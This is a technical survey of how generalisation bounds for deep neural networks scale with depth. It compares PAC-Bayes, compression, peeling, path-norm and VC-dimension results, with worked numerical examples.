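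An h × h matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/h has a spectral norm of about 2, but it leaves the length of a typical vector almost unchanged. In a ten-layer network of such matrices, the proof multiplies the effect of noise in one layer by the spectral norms of the other nine, which gives a factor of about 2⁹ = 512. Using typical stretching instead of worst-case stretching would make the bound about 500 times smaller and remove the exponential growth with depth.

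The lemma also assumes alignment across layers, since it adds the lengths of the L errors as if they all pointed the same way at the output. But the noise in different layers is independent with mean zero, so for small noise the squared lengths add on average, and L errors of equal length combine to √L times the length of one, rather than L times. The noise could then be √L times larger, which would reduce the L² in the KL divergence to L and the explicit factor in the bound from L^(3/2) to L.

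The proof also assumes that the noise matrix acts on the signal with its full spectral norm, but this matters much less. The noise typically moves a fixed unit vector by σ√h, while the proof allows for σ√(2h ln(4Lh)), which is 4.6 times as much for ten layers of width 1,000.

The KL formula is exact for these two Gaussians, so summing it over layers adds no such pessimism. Centring the prior on the initial random weights can make the sum smaller, because only the distance moved in training then counts. The sum still has L terms, but they shrink if each layer moves less in a deeper network.

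The original proof cannot use these savings, because they hold for one input at a time. The margin lemma requires a single draw of the noise to be harmless at every possible input, including one where the errors line up. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* avoids this requirement by bounding the error of the noisy network itself. Under conditions that keep the signals in neighbouring layers from cancelling, its bound grows only linearly with depth.

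### Noise stability and compression

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, measured how noise travels through a trained network. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise to the input of a layer. The noise vector was 10% as long as the input vector. The relative error fell quickly as the noise passed through the later layers.

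A layer's noise sensitivity is low when the signal lies along directions that the weights stretch strongly, because noise spreads over all directions. For a matrix W and input x, the noise sensitivity is ‖W‖_F²‖x‖²/‖Wx‖². Consider a diagonal matrix with one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 1. The sensitivity is 2 for a signal along the first axis and 200 for a signal along any other axis.

Their bound uses two measured numbers for each layer, and larger values mean more stability. The layer cushion μ_i is the smallest value of ‖W_i x‖/(‖W_i‖_F‖x‖) over the training data, where x is the vector entering the layer. The interlayer cushion μ_{i→} applies the same ratio to the Jacobians from layer i to the layers above it, which describe how a small change in layer i affects those layers.

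A stable network can be compressed. Arora and colleagues replace each weight matrix by its projections onto a few random matrices, chosen before seeing the data, so that fewer numbers describe the network. Counting these numbers gives a guarantee in which, up to logarithms, the test error exceeds the training margin error by at most about

√( c² L² · max‖f(x)‖² · Σ 1/(μ_i² μ_{i→}²) / (γ² n) ),

where c measures how much the ReLU shortens a layer's vector, and max‖f(x)‖ is the length of the longest output on the training data.

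The bound no longer contains the product of norms. It still contains a sum with one term per layer and a factor of L², which again arises because the layers share one permitted error. The interlayer cushion is at most 1/√h by definition, so each term in the sum is at least h. The bound is therefore at least of order √(L³h/n) · max‖f(x)‖/γ. This is the minimum of the PAC-Bayes bound with B·s₁s₂⋯s_L replaced by the largest output norm observed. The theorem also requires the noise to pass through the network almost linearly, and this requirement gets stricter with depth because a smoothness number must be at least 3L. Arora and colleagues say that a stronger assumption about how the deviation from linearity shrinks with the noise would remove this condition.

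The cushions do differ between networks that generalise and networks that do not. Arora and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with shuffled ones. Both networks fitted their training data perfectly, but validation accuracy was 77% with true labels and 10% with shuffled labels. The network trained on true labels had larger layer cushions and less contraction.

However, they left out factors such as depth and log h when computing their bound, which they said "probably are an artifact of the proof". For layer 15 of VGG-19, they report about 27,000 effective parameters, compared with 2.4 million actual parameters. Restoring the depth factor, L² = 361, raises the effective count to 9.6 million, more than the layer contains. The restored count exceeds the actual count in all seven layers for which they list counts. The network therefore looks compressible by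 this measure only if the explicit depth factor is an artefact.

### Guarantees for the original network

The guarantee of Arora and colleagues covers only the compressed network. The two networks agree on the training data but could differ on new data, and a direct estimate of that difference leads back to the VC bound. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, obtained a better estimate by measuring the Rademacher complexity only of differences that are small on average. For weight matrices close to low rank, their bound scales as

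L^(1+1/(2α)) · κ^(1/α) · √(h/n),

where α is the rate at which the eigenvalues fall off and κ limits how much the layers between two points of the network can stretch a change. The explicit power is 3/2 at α = 1 and approaches 1 when the eigenvalues fall off quickly. Growth of κ with depth also does less damage when α is large.

Nagarajan and Kolter kept PAC-Bayes but weakened the condition in the margin lemma. For each input, most draws of the noise must leave the output nearly unchanged, but the exceptions may differ from one input to another. This lets them use Jacobians measured at actual inputs instead of norms that hold for all inputs.

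The difficulty is that the network must also be stable on new data, and one can check stability only on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter carry it over one layer at a time. They require hidden vectors and Jacobians that are not too large on the training data, and they require every pre-activation, the number that enters a ReLU, to be well away from zero, so that noise does not switch units on or off. If these conditions hold in the lower layers, noise hardly changes the corresponding quantities in the next layer. A PAC-Bayes argument then shows that the next layer's conditions also hold on most new data. Each step adds an error term, so the final bound has a factor of L in front:

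L · √( Σ ‖W_i − Z_i‖_F² / (σ² n) ),

where Z_i are the initial weights of layer i and the sum runs over all layers.

The permitted noise σ depends on the largest of five measured quantities. The one for the output multiplies the length of the vector entering each layer by the size of the Jacobian from that layer to the output, then sums these products over all layers. If the products are about equal, the sum grows as L. If each layer also moves a fixed distance in training, the whole bound grows as L · L · √L = L^(5/2). This bound removes the norm product, but its explicit dependence on depth is worse than that of the bound it was meant to improve.

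Nagarajan and Kolter tested the exchange on networks of width 40 trained on handwritten digits. Apart from the term for pre-activations, the quantities that determine σ grew with depth as about 1.57^L, while the corresponding term with spectral norms grew as 2.15^L. Ten more layers multiplied the first by about 90 and the second by about 2,100. The assumption of alignment accounted for much, but not all, of the exponential growth in these networks. The rest came from Jacobians and hidden vectors measured on the training data, along with the sums over layers.

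The new bound was orders of magnitude larger than the older ones for shallower networks, and was smaller only at 28 layers. The main reason is that the smallest pre-activation can be arbitrarily close to zero, which inflates the term that depends on it. Leaving out the 5% of training examples with the smallest pre-activations reduced this term to around 10⁴, and ignoring half the units in each layer reduced it to around 100, but neither change gives a valid guarantee. Nagarajan and Kolter regard the problem as a limitation of the conditions they chose, because a realistic amount of noise flips only a small share of the units.

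### Unequal noise across the weights

All these PAC-Bayes proofs add equal noise to every weight, although some weights affect the output much more than others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise vary. They list all the noise in one vector u and look for a sensitivity matrix A such that, at every input, no score changes by more than ‖Au‖. They then choose the noise covariance σ²R that minimises an upper limit on the KL divergence. The solution is

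R = ( I + 16κ‖w‖²/γ² · AᵀA )⁻¹,

where w is the vector of all the weights and κ is here a constant of about 4. Directions to which the output is sensitive receive less noise.

The resulting bound depends on the choice of A. For a general fully connected network, A is a multiple of the identity matrix within each layer, and the bound is of order

√( B² L² h² · s₁²s₂²⋯s_L² · Σ ‖W_i‖_F²/s_i² / (γ² n) ).

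The bound of Yi and colleagues keeps the norm product, the L² and the sum over layers, so the explicit factor for similar layers is still L^(3/2). The only change from the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is that h² replaces h ln(Lh). This makes the bound smaller only when L exceeds e^h/h, which is about 2,200 layers at a width of 10 and more than 10^431 at a width of 1,000. For ten layers of width 1,000, the new bound is about ten times larger, ignoring constants. Yi and colleagues describe it as tighter for deep networks because it removes a logarithm of L.

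The L² remains because the framework keeps the assumption that the layers' errors align. The factor √L in each layer's part of A comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the squared length of a sum of L vectors is at most L times the sum of their squared lengths. The two are equal only when all the vectors are the same. For independent errors with mean zero, the average squared length of the sum equals the sum of the average squared lengths, with no factor of L. Unequal noise helps with differences between weights but doesn't change this step.

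Another version replaces h² with the number of output labels K, on the grounds that a small change in a layer's weights can affect K scores in at most K independent ways. With ten labels and a width of 1,000, this would make the bound about 30 times smaller than that of Neyshabur and colleagues, again ignoring constants and with the same L² and norm product. This gain is less secure than the general result because the proof replaces the change in output with its first-order approximation and drops the remainder. The K directions also vary with the input, but the margin lemma needs one matrix A that works for all inputs. Yi and colleagues say that if the architecture does not enforce the assumed structure, the bound must return to its general form to be valid.

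For ResNets, the product becomes (s₁+1)(s₂+1)⋯(s_L+1). Yi and colleagues write that adding each layer's output to its input prevents exponential amplification across depth. Their formula supports this only if the spectral norms shrink as layers are added. With 100 layers, the product is about 14,000 if each norm is 0.1 and 2.7 if each is 0.01. Their two bounds for convolutional networks are computed from filters rather than full weight matrices, which gives smaller numbers, but both still contain L² and a product over layers.

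The table gives the explicit power of L when all layers are alike and the measured quantities do not change with depth.

| Bound | Explicit factor | In place of a pure norm product | Network covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | L^(3/2) | nothing, the spectral norms remain | original |
| Arora and colleagues | L^(3/2) | longest output, cushions | compressed |
| Nagarajan and Kolter | L^(5/2) | Jacobians, hidden vectors, smallest pre-activation | original |
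| Yi and colleagues, fully connected | L^(3/2) | nothing, the spectral norms remain | original |

*Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Farghly and colleagues, 2022) avoids the perturbation step by using the random initial weights as the only source of noise. Its bound contains neither L nor a norm product, but it can still grow with depth implicitly, because it depends on the second derivatives of the training loss, summed over all weights and along the whole training path.

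### What a KL divergence between weights counts

PAC-Bayes bounds can also grow for a reason unrelated to noise. The KL divergence compares distributions over weights, but the error depends only on the function the network computes, and many sets of weights give the same function. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single hidden ReLU unit. Multiplying the weight into the unit by a positive number λ and dividing the weight out of it by λ does not change the function. Suppose that both weights are 1, the posterior has a standard deviation of 1 around each, and the prior is a standard Gaussian. The KL divergence is then 1, and rescaling the posterior with λ = 10 raises it to about 99.

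The proof of Neyshabur and colleagues removes a little of this arbitrariness by giving all layers the same spectral norm. But every hidden unit can be rescaled separately, so a network can be rescaled in about h(L − 1) independent ways. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that a PAC-Bayes bound remains valid if one first maps the weights to a description that rescaling does not change, and that this mapping never increases the KL divergence. The resulting divergence is hard to compute exactly, so they search for the best fixed rescaling instead. For fully connected networks on handwritten digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this typically cut the KL divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

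Reordering the units within a hidden layer also leaves the network's predictions unchanged. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) shows that a posterior centred on one ordering can make exactly the same predictions as one that is spread evenly over all orderings, but have a larger KL divergence. With a prior that treats all weights alike, spreading the posterior lowers the KL divergence by up to ln(h!) for each hidden layer of width h. At a width of 1,000 this is about 5,900 per layer, or 53,000 for a network with L = 10. With 50,000 training examples and no training errors, a KL divergence of 53,000 on its own gives an error bound of 0.65, compared with 0.11 for the 5,900 of a single hidden layer. This part of the KL divergence grows linearly with depth and reflects only the numbering of the units.

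The full saving requires noise so small that the orderings do not overlap. The norm-based proofs use noise that small, but their KL divergences are so large that the saving hardly matters. In the ten-layer example with a bound of 1,700, the KL divergence is about 9 billion. Symmetries therefore explain almost none of the growth with depth in those bounds. They could matter more for the bounds that Dziugaite and Roy and others optimise numerically, where a few thousand units of KL divergence can determine whether a bound is vacuous. However, those bounds use broader noise, which makes the orderings overlap more and so reduces the saving.

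## Proofs that weaken or remove the depth factor

For one family of networks, any bound that grows with depth is unnecessarily loose. In the ultra-thin networks of Golowich and colleagues, every layer after the first has a single weight, so the whole network computes the same function as a single ReLU unit. Conversely, adding L − 1 layers of weight 1 after any single unit gives a network of depth L that computes the same function. So for a given limit on the product of norms, the class contains the same functions at every depth, and its Rademacher complexity cannot depend on L.

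Golowich and colleagues argue that a satisfactory analysis should also be independent of depth for this class. Their own √L theorem does not meet that standard, since at 100 layers it gives a value about 13 times too large. For these networks, the √L is an artefact of the proof. Networks whose layers are full matrices need a different argument, because their layers do not collapse into one unit.

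### Replacing one layer with a rank-1 matrix

If a network has no ReLUs and all its matrices are diagonal with Frobenius norm 1, it multiplies each input coordinate by the product of the matching diagonal entries. If every matrix spreads its norm evenly over the same two coordinates, those entries are 1/√2, and twenty layers shrink the input about a thousandfold. If the network is deep, its output stays at a useful size only if almost every matrix puts nearly all its norm on the same coordinate, which makes those matrices nearly rank 1.

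Golowich and colleagues show a similar result for ReLU networks. Let M be the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, and suppose that the product of their spectral norms, s₁s₂⋯s_L, is at least Γ. If the network has one output and its inputs have length at most B, a lower limit of γ/B excludes only networks that cannot reach a margin of γ on any input, because the output has length at most B·s₁s₂⋯s_L.

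Each layer's Frobenius norm is at least its spectral norm, and the L ratios between the two multiply to at most M/Γ. If M/Γ is 10, no more than six layers can have a ratio of √2 or above, whether the network has ten layers or a thousand. Among the first r layers, at least one has a ratio of at most (M/Γ)^(1/r), which approaches 1 as r grows. That matrix is close to s·uvᵀ, where s is its spectral norm and u and v are vectors of length 1. Putting s·uvᵀ in its place changes the output by at most

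2 · B · s₁s₂⋯s_L · √( ln(M/Γ) / r ).

In the modified network, the layers below the new matrix compute a single number, and the layers above compute the output from that number alone. Golowich and colleagues then let the upper part be any function of one variable with the same limit on its slope. At a given precision there are few such functions, so allowing all of them multiplies the complexity of the lower part by only about (ln n)^(3/2). The lower part has at most r layers, however large L is.

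The number r is free. A small r gives a shallow lower part, with a complexity of order √(r/n), but a large replacement error, of order 1/√r. At r ≈ √n, both are of order n^(−1/4). The full result for the margin class F_γ is

R(F_γ) ≲ (BM/γ) · min{ (ln n)^(3/4) · √(ln(M/Γ)) / n^(1/4), √(L/n) },

where a logarithm below 1 counts as 1.

The first expression doesn't contain L, but it falls slowly with n. Halving it takes about 16 times as many examples, compared with 4 times for a bound of order 1/√n. With 50,000 examples and M/Γ no larger than e, it is smaller than √(L/n) only for networks with more than about 8,000 layers, so the theorem makes little numerical difference at ordinary depths. The theorem does show that a fixed number of examples is enough for a given accuracy at any depth, provided M and M/Γ stay fixed.

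The same replacement also removes the L^(3/2) from the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues. With limits on the Frobenius norms, the bound then shrinks only as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes about 256 times as many examples.

Keeping M/Γ fixed is a strong condition. If every layer has a ratio of 2, then M is 2^L times the spectral product and ln(M/Γ) is at least 0.69L, so the expression without L still grows as √L. The argument removes depth only when almost all layers are nearly rank 1, and these networks resemble the ultra-thin ones. Whether training produces such layers is a separate question.

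### Peeling in stages

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, removed the √L in the opposite case, where the matrices are far from rank 1, and kept the 1/√n rate. Let M_i and s_i be the limits on the Frobenius and spectral norms of layer i, and define

ρ_k = (s₁s₂⋯s_k) / (M₁M₂⋯M_k).

This ratio, which Sellke writes as R(d), starts at ρ₀ = 1 and never increases. The theorem states that

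R ≤ 15 · B · M₁M₂⋯M_L · √( ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_{L−1} ) / √n.

Since no ratio exceeds 1, the sum is at most L, and the explicit factor never grows faster than √L.

The proof refines the peeling argument of Golowich and colleagues, which removes all L layers using a single value of λ. Peeling each layer adds ln 2/λ to the bound, and random fluctuations in the match with the signs ε_i limit how large λ can be. Sellke peels in stages and chooses a new λ for each. The first k layers produce vectors of length at most B·s₁s₂⋯s_k, so flipping one sign changes their match only slightly. Relative to the Frobenius norms, the fluctuations at layer k are smaller by the factor ρ_k. This allows a larger λ, so peeling g layers above layer k adds about ρ_k√g instead of √g. Sellke starts a new stage each time ρ_k has halved.

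If every weight matrix has a spectral norm half its Frobenius norm, then ρ_k = 2^(−k), the sum stays below 2 at any depth, and the bound is at most 21.2 · BM/√n, where M is again the product of the Frobenius norms. The theorem of Golowich and colleagues has the factor √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 instead, which exceeds 21.2 only from about 295 layers onwards.

This late crossover comes from loose constants. At one step, Sellke uses a constant of 5 where the estimate of Golowich and colleagues gives 1/2, and counts 1 for each layer instead of ln 2. With the tighter values, the staged argument gives a factor of at most 3.3 and improves on the √L theorem for networks with three or more layers.

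The more serious problem is the size of M. In this example the Frobenius product is 2^L times the spectral product. If M is 1, the outputs of a ten-layer network are at most about 0.001 times as long as its longest input, and at 100 layers the factor is about 10^(−30). If the spectral product is 1 instead, M is 1,024 at ten layers and doubles with each added layer. The error guarantee divides the bound by the margin, which cannot exceed the largest output, so a factor of at least 2^L remains in both cases.

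A short calculation extends the point to all choices of norms. Because the ratios never increase, their sum is at least L·ρ_L, and M equals s₁s₂⋯s_L/ρ_L. Therefore

M · √( ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_{L−1} ) ≥ s₁s₂⋯s_L · √( L/ρ_L ) ≥ s₁s₂⋯s_L · √L.

Sellke's bound always grows at least as fast as √L relative to the largest margin that the norms allow. The sum of ratios stays small only when the Frobenius product exceeds the spectral product by enough to outweigh the reduction in the sum. When the layers are nearly rank 1, the two products stay close, but the ratios are close to 1, so the sum is close to L. For the ultra-thin networks, it is exactly L.

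### Path norms

The bounds above multiply one norm per layer, which can greatly overstate how much a network amplifies its input. The path norm instead multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input to the output, then adds these products over all routes.

For example, a network with one input and two hidden units might have an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 for the first unit, and 0.1 and 10 for the second. The path norm is 10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The corresponding product of layer norms is the largest incoming weight times the sum of the outgoing weights, or 10 × 10.1 = 101. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the product of weights along every route unchanged. The path norm therefore doesn't depend on this arbitrary choice of scale, whereas KL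 divergences between weights do. Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2015 that a network can always be rescaled in this way so that its product of layer norms equals its path norm.

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, built a theory of deep networks around this norm. Their class for depth L contains all functions that ReLU networks with a path norm of at most 1 can compute or approximate, with no limit on width. They bound its Rademacher complexity by

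2C · √( (L ln 2 + ln(d+1)) / n ),

where d is the number of input coordinates and C depends on the inputs and the limits on the first layer. For a larger path norm, one multiplies the bound by that norm. The proof uses the peeling step inside an exponential, so the √L survives. With the 3,072 input coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, going from 10 to 100 layers multiplies the bound by 2.3.

Other activations can give a worse bound. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, has a maximum slope of about 1.13, and the bound includes this slope as a factor for each hidden layer. At 100 layers, these factors multiply to about 160,000.

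The path norm can also grow with depth. It doubles with each layer whose weights form a 4-by-4 matrix with entries of ±1/2 that preserves the length of every vector, because taking absolute values removes the cancellation between positive and negative weights. Identity layers leave the path norm unchanged, although they increase the product of Frobenius norms.

Weight decay limits the path norm just as it limits the product of Frobenius norms. Nakhleh and Nowak show that the path norm of a network with L layers is at most (Q/L)^(L/2), where Q is the sum of all squared weights. They stress that the exponent L/2 is not an artefact of their proof, because multiplying every layer by a multiplies the function by a^L but Q by only a².

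### Where depth has almost no effect

For networks with a single input between −1 and 1, Nakhleh and Nowak removed the depth factor. If a deep ReLU network with a path norm of at most 1 computes a function, a two-layer network with a path norm of at most 2 can compute it too, provided the two-layer network can be infinitely wide. The Rademacher complexity at any depth is therefore at most twice that of two-layer networks with a path norm of at most 1. They also show that the constant 2 cannot be smaller.

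The proof tracks a quantity I(f), which adds up all changes in the slope of f and includes terms for its values and slopes at the two ends of the interval. A ReLU can create a new kink where f crosses zero, but it also flattens f wherever f is negative, and the combined effect never increases I. Combining functions with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 doesn't increase it either. The straight lines at the first layer have I ≤ 2, so the functions at every later layer do too. The two-layer norm of f is at most I(f).

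This is consistent with a well-known example of what depth can do, because extra layers cannot create the oscillations at a fixed path norm that they can at a fixed number of units. In the example, a triangle-shaped function T, composed with itself L times, gives a sawtooth with 2^L − 1 kinks, which a deep network can compute with only three units per hidden layer. But the network's path norm is at least 2^L(2^L − 1), about a million at L = 10. The scaled-down triangle T/6 has a path norm of at most 1, but composing it with itself only makes it smaller, without adding kinks.

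With several inputs, the result still limits how much the slope of any function in the class can change along a line through the origin. For input vectors of length at most 1, and suitable limits on the first layer, the total change is at most 2, whatever the depth. This does not remove the √L from the complexity bound. Nakhleh and Nowak know of pyramid-shaped functions that require a third layer at finite path norm, but of no function that requires a fourth, so the √L may be an artefact for several inputs too.

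### Residual networks with shrinking layers

Making a ResNet's corrections smaller as layers are added can keep the total change to the input bounded. *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* uses layers of the form

x_{l+1} = x_l + (T/L) · [ W_l σ(V_l x_l + b_l) + c_l ],

where T is a fixed number. As L grows, the network approaches a differential equation that runs for time T. If b limits the size of all weight matrices and bias vectors, the leading term of the bound contains the factor

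e^(2Tb²) / √n

for ReLU networks, and it doesn't contain L. The exponential is what remains of a product over layers, since L factors of 1 + 2Tb²/L multiply to at most e^(2Tb²).

With T = 1, the exponential is 7.4 for b = 1 and about 3,000 for b = 2, regardless of the number of layers. An ordinary ResNet does not divide its corrections by L, which corresponds to T = L, so for ten layers and b = 1 the exponential is about 500 million. The bound is independent of depth only for networks in which each layer's correction shrinks as the number of layers grows. An earlier bound by Marion for the same limit has a rate of n^(−1/4) and depends on L times the largest difference between the weights of neighbouring layers. It stays bounded only if neighbouring layers become more alike as L grows.

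The paper compares its result with a bound by E, Ma and Wang that uses a weighted path norm and does not require the layers to be scaled by 1/L. The norm doubles a path's weight for each correction the path passes through rather than skips. The bound has no separate depth factor because the norm already includes these doublings, which correspond to the factor of 2 in each step of the oldest peeling proof.

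For example, in a ResNet with one unit per layer where the weights in each correction multiply to a, the ordinary path norm is proportional to (1+a)^L and the weighted path norm to (1+2a)^L. If a = 1/L, (1+2a)^L stays below e², about 7.4, at any depth. If a = 0.1 and L = 100, (1+2a)^L is about 80 million, while (1+a)^L is about 14,000.

### Counting the directions that features use

The sum over layers that Li and Xu compute for each trained network replaces norms with a count of dimensions. In simplified form, their bound for fully connected networks is

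test loss − training loss ≲ √( (1/n) · Σ (h_l + h_{l−1}) · d_l ),

where h_l is the width of layer l and the sum runs over all layers. The number d_l measures how many directions the vectors entering layer l use to a noticeable extent, with a logarithmic weight for each direction. Li and Xu call the whole sum the Riemannian dimension.

The covering proof of Bartlett and colleagues divides a permitted error among the L layers, which multiplies each layer's term by L². The increase is smaller when a proof counts the directions in which a unit's inputs vary. If there are only r such directions, describing the unit's weights to precision ε takes about r·ln(1/ε) nats, and making the precision L times finer adds only r·ln L. Li and Xu still combine the layers' errors with a worst-case inequality, as the PAC-Bayes proofs do, but in their proof this step adds only a logarithmic dependence on depth.

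Some proofs also move the product of the layers' norms inside a logarithm. Adding ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, would make an older bound 1,024 times larger. In these proofs, the logarithm of the squared product adds about 14 to the weight of each direction.

The bound can still grow with L. If every layer has width h, uses r directions and has a spectral norm s above 1, the logarithm for each layer grows with the number of layers above it, so the sum grows as L² and the bound as L. At s = 1, the bound grows as about √L. Each layer also adds at least ln n to the sum, even if its features use no directions. These terms alone make the bound at least about 0.15 for 110 layers and 50,000 examples, ignoring constants.

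The bound therefore shrinks with depth only if the number of directions falls fast enough to offset the extra terms. In ResNets that Li and Xu trained on CIFAR-10, the Riemannian dimension was 8.8 million at 20 layers, 10 million at 32 and 2.6 million at 110. The lowest value is still about 50 times the number of training images, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks, not ResNets.

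The general theorem also uses the features of the whole data distribution, which nobody can observe. Li and Xu have a version that uses only the training data, but it assumes that directions with little variation on the training examples also have little on new data. They leave open whether this assumption follows from simpler properties of the learned features.

### Activations without the ReLU's scaling property

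The ReLU peeling proofs for Frobenius norms depend on the property σ(cz) = cσ(z) for positive c. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, allow any activation with σ(0) = 0 and a slope of at most 1. If all the spectral limits are at least 1, they obtain, up to a constant,

R ≲ L · (ln n)^(3(L−1)/2) · M · s₁s₂⋯s_{L−2} · B/√n.

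Every extra layer adds another factor of (ln n)^(3/2), about 36 for 50,000 examples. In the rank-1 argument, a factor of this size appears only once. With all norms equal to 1 and ten layers, the expression is about 4 × 10¹², compared with 0.021 for the √L theorem with ReLUs. There is no evidence that smooth activations overfit so much more than ReLUs. The bound was the first for general activations to use Frobenius norms without depending on width, and it depends on depth this way because there was no better way to peel off layers with these activations.

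Magen and Shamir also prove a bound that does not contain L at all. It limits only the Frobenius norm A of the first layer and the product P of the spectral norms of the others. The proof replaces the first matrix with one of rank about (PA/ε)², where ε is the desired complexity, and treats everything above it as an arbitrary function of that many variables with a slope of at most P. This resembles the rank-1 argument, but functions of many variables form a much larger class than functions of one. The number of examples required is

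(PA/ε)^( c(PA/ε)² ),

where c is an unspecified constant. For P = A = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10^(100c).

Magen and Shamir show that the enlarged class can require exponentially many examples, even with a single weight matrix followed by a suitable function with limited slope. Their function acts on the whole vector at once, so the result doesn't establish how many examples ordinary networks with entry-by-entry activations need.

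### Removed or moved

To separate the cases, the table shows how each bound grows with L, for fixed n, on two networks that each compute the same function at every depth. One is an ultra-thin network whose later weights all equal 1. The other has hidden layers equal to the 4-by-4 identity, each with a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 2.

| Bound | Ultra-thin network | Identity layers | What happened to the depth factor |
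|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, peeling | √L | 2^L · √L | reduced to √L, with the rest in the Frobenius norms |
| Golowich and colleagues, rank-1 argument | none | 2^L · √L | removed for nearly rank-1 layers, at the rate n^(−1/4) |
| Sellke | √L | 2^L | moved into the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms |
| Nakhleh and Nowak, several inputs | √L | √L | reduced to √L, with the rest in the path norm |
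| Nakhleh and Nowak, one input | none | none | removed at a fixed path norm |
| Li and Xu | about √L | about √L | moved into the count of directions and its logarithms |
| Magen and Shamir, peeling | L · (ln n)^(3(L−1)/2) | 2^L · L · (ln n)^(3(L−1)/2) | not removed |
| Magen and Shamir, first-layer bound | none | none | removed, with a sample size exponential in the norms |

Two of the bounds are for residual networks, a different architecture. The bound in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* depends on depth through the total time T, which stays fixed as layers are added only if each layer's contribution shrinks. E, Ma and Wang's bound depends on depth through the weights that their norm gives to paths through many residual branches.

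## Lower bounds: what extra layers can do in the worst case

If the weights can have any size, growth with depth is not an artefact of the proofs. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, took all ReLU networks with p parameters and L layers and bounded the largest VC dimension among them from both sides:

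c · pL · ln(p/L) ≤ largest VC dimension ≤ C · pL · ln p,

where c and C are constants. The two sides differ only in the constants and the logarithm, so no better proof can remove the L. An upper bound from 1998 had an additional term of order pL², and that extra factor of L did turn out to be an artefact.

Suppose a network keeps a million parameters while its depth rises from 10 layers to 100. Its layers shrink from about 316 units to about 100, yet the largest possible VC dimension grows roughly tenfold. If the width stays fixed, the number of parameters also rises, and the VC dimension grows as L². The usual guarantee is proportional to the square root of the VC dimension, so its depth factor is about √L for a fixed number of parameters and L for a fixed width. The VC dimension also determines, up to constants, how many examples a learner needs on the least favourable data, so on such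 data a deeper network with the same number of parameters does need more examples.

### Where the factor of L comes from

The proof of the upper bound fixes m inputs and varies the parameters. At each input, each ReLU is either on or off. The on/off pattern in layer i depends on all the parameters up to and including that layer, and if there are p_i of them, the layer can add at most about

(2e · m · h · i / p_i)^(p_i)

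patterns. These numbers multiply across layers, so the exponents add up to p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L, which is at most pL. A network that can give m points all 2^m possible labellings needs at least that many patterns, so m can exceed the sum of exponents only by a logarithmic factor.

A parameter in the first layer counts L times in this sum, and a parameter in the last layer counts once. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues call the average count the effective depth. For a network of ten layers with equal numbers of parameters, the effective depth is 5.5. It rises to 9.55 if the first layer holds 91% of the parameters and each other layer holds 1%, and falls to 1.45 if the last layer holds the 91% instead.

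The result is different for threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. Once the outputs of the lower layers are known, a layer's output pattern depends only on its own parameters, so each parameter counts once. The largest VC dimension is therefore of order p ln p at any depth. Depth matters for ReLU networks because a ReLU outputs a real number, which can carry any amount of detail to the layers above.

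### A sawtooth from two units

Two ReLUs are enough to build the triangle function T behind the sawtooth:

T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the output of T into a second copy of T doubles the number of peaks, because the second copy rises and falls once while the first rises and again while the first falls. A chain of k copies has 2^k straight pieces.

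Twenty hidden layers of two units each give 1,048,576 pieces with only 121 parameters, counting biases. A network with one hidden layer would need more than a million units to match this, since each unit adds at most one kink. A layer of h units multiplies the number of pieces by at most h + 1, because each unit can cross zero at most once within each existing piece, so L such layers give at most (h + 1)^L pieces. Matus Telgarsky showed in 2016, as Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues summarise it, that there are networks with L layers and about L units that a network with only about L^(1/3) layers cannot approximate unless its number of units is exponential in L^(1/3).

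A network can compute a function with many pieces and still be unable to fit arbitrary labels. The architecture with twenty hidden layers of two units can compute a function with over a million pieces, but the explicit version of the upper bound limits its VC dimension to about 21,000. The same 121 parameters determine every tooth, so changing them to move one tooth also moves others. The number of oscillations can grow exponentially with the depth L, while the capacity to fit arbitrary labels grows only about linearly in L for a given number of parameters.

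### Storing labels in the digits of the weights

The proof of the lower bound on the VC dimension constructs a network that uses its depth to read labels stored in its weights. Suppose the points form a grid of 1,000 columns and 1,000 rows, and each input specifies a column and a row. The first layer has one weight for each column, and the weight's 1,000 binary digits are the labels of the points in that column. The first layer selects the weight for the given column, and the later layers strip off its digits one at a time and output the digit for the given row.

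Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues give exact parameter and layer counts for the network. With 33,002 parameters and 5,003 layers, it can give the million points any labels. Stripping off five digits at a time reduces the depth to 1,003 layers but raises the parameter count to 109,802. A fully connected network with the same 2,000 input coordinates, one hidden layer of 16 units and 32,033 parameters has a VC dimension of at most about 660,000, so the deep network can fit some labelings of the million points that the shallow one cannot fit with any choice of weights.

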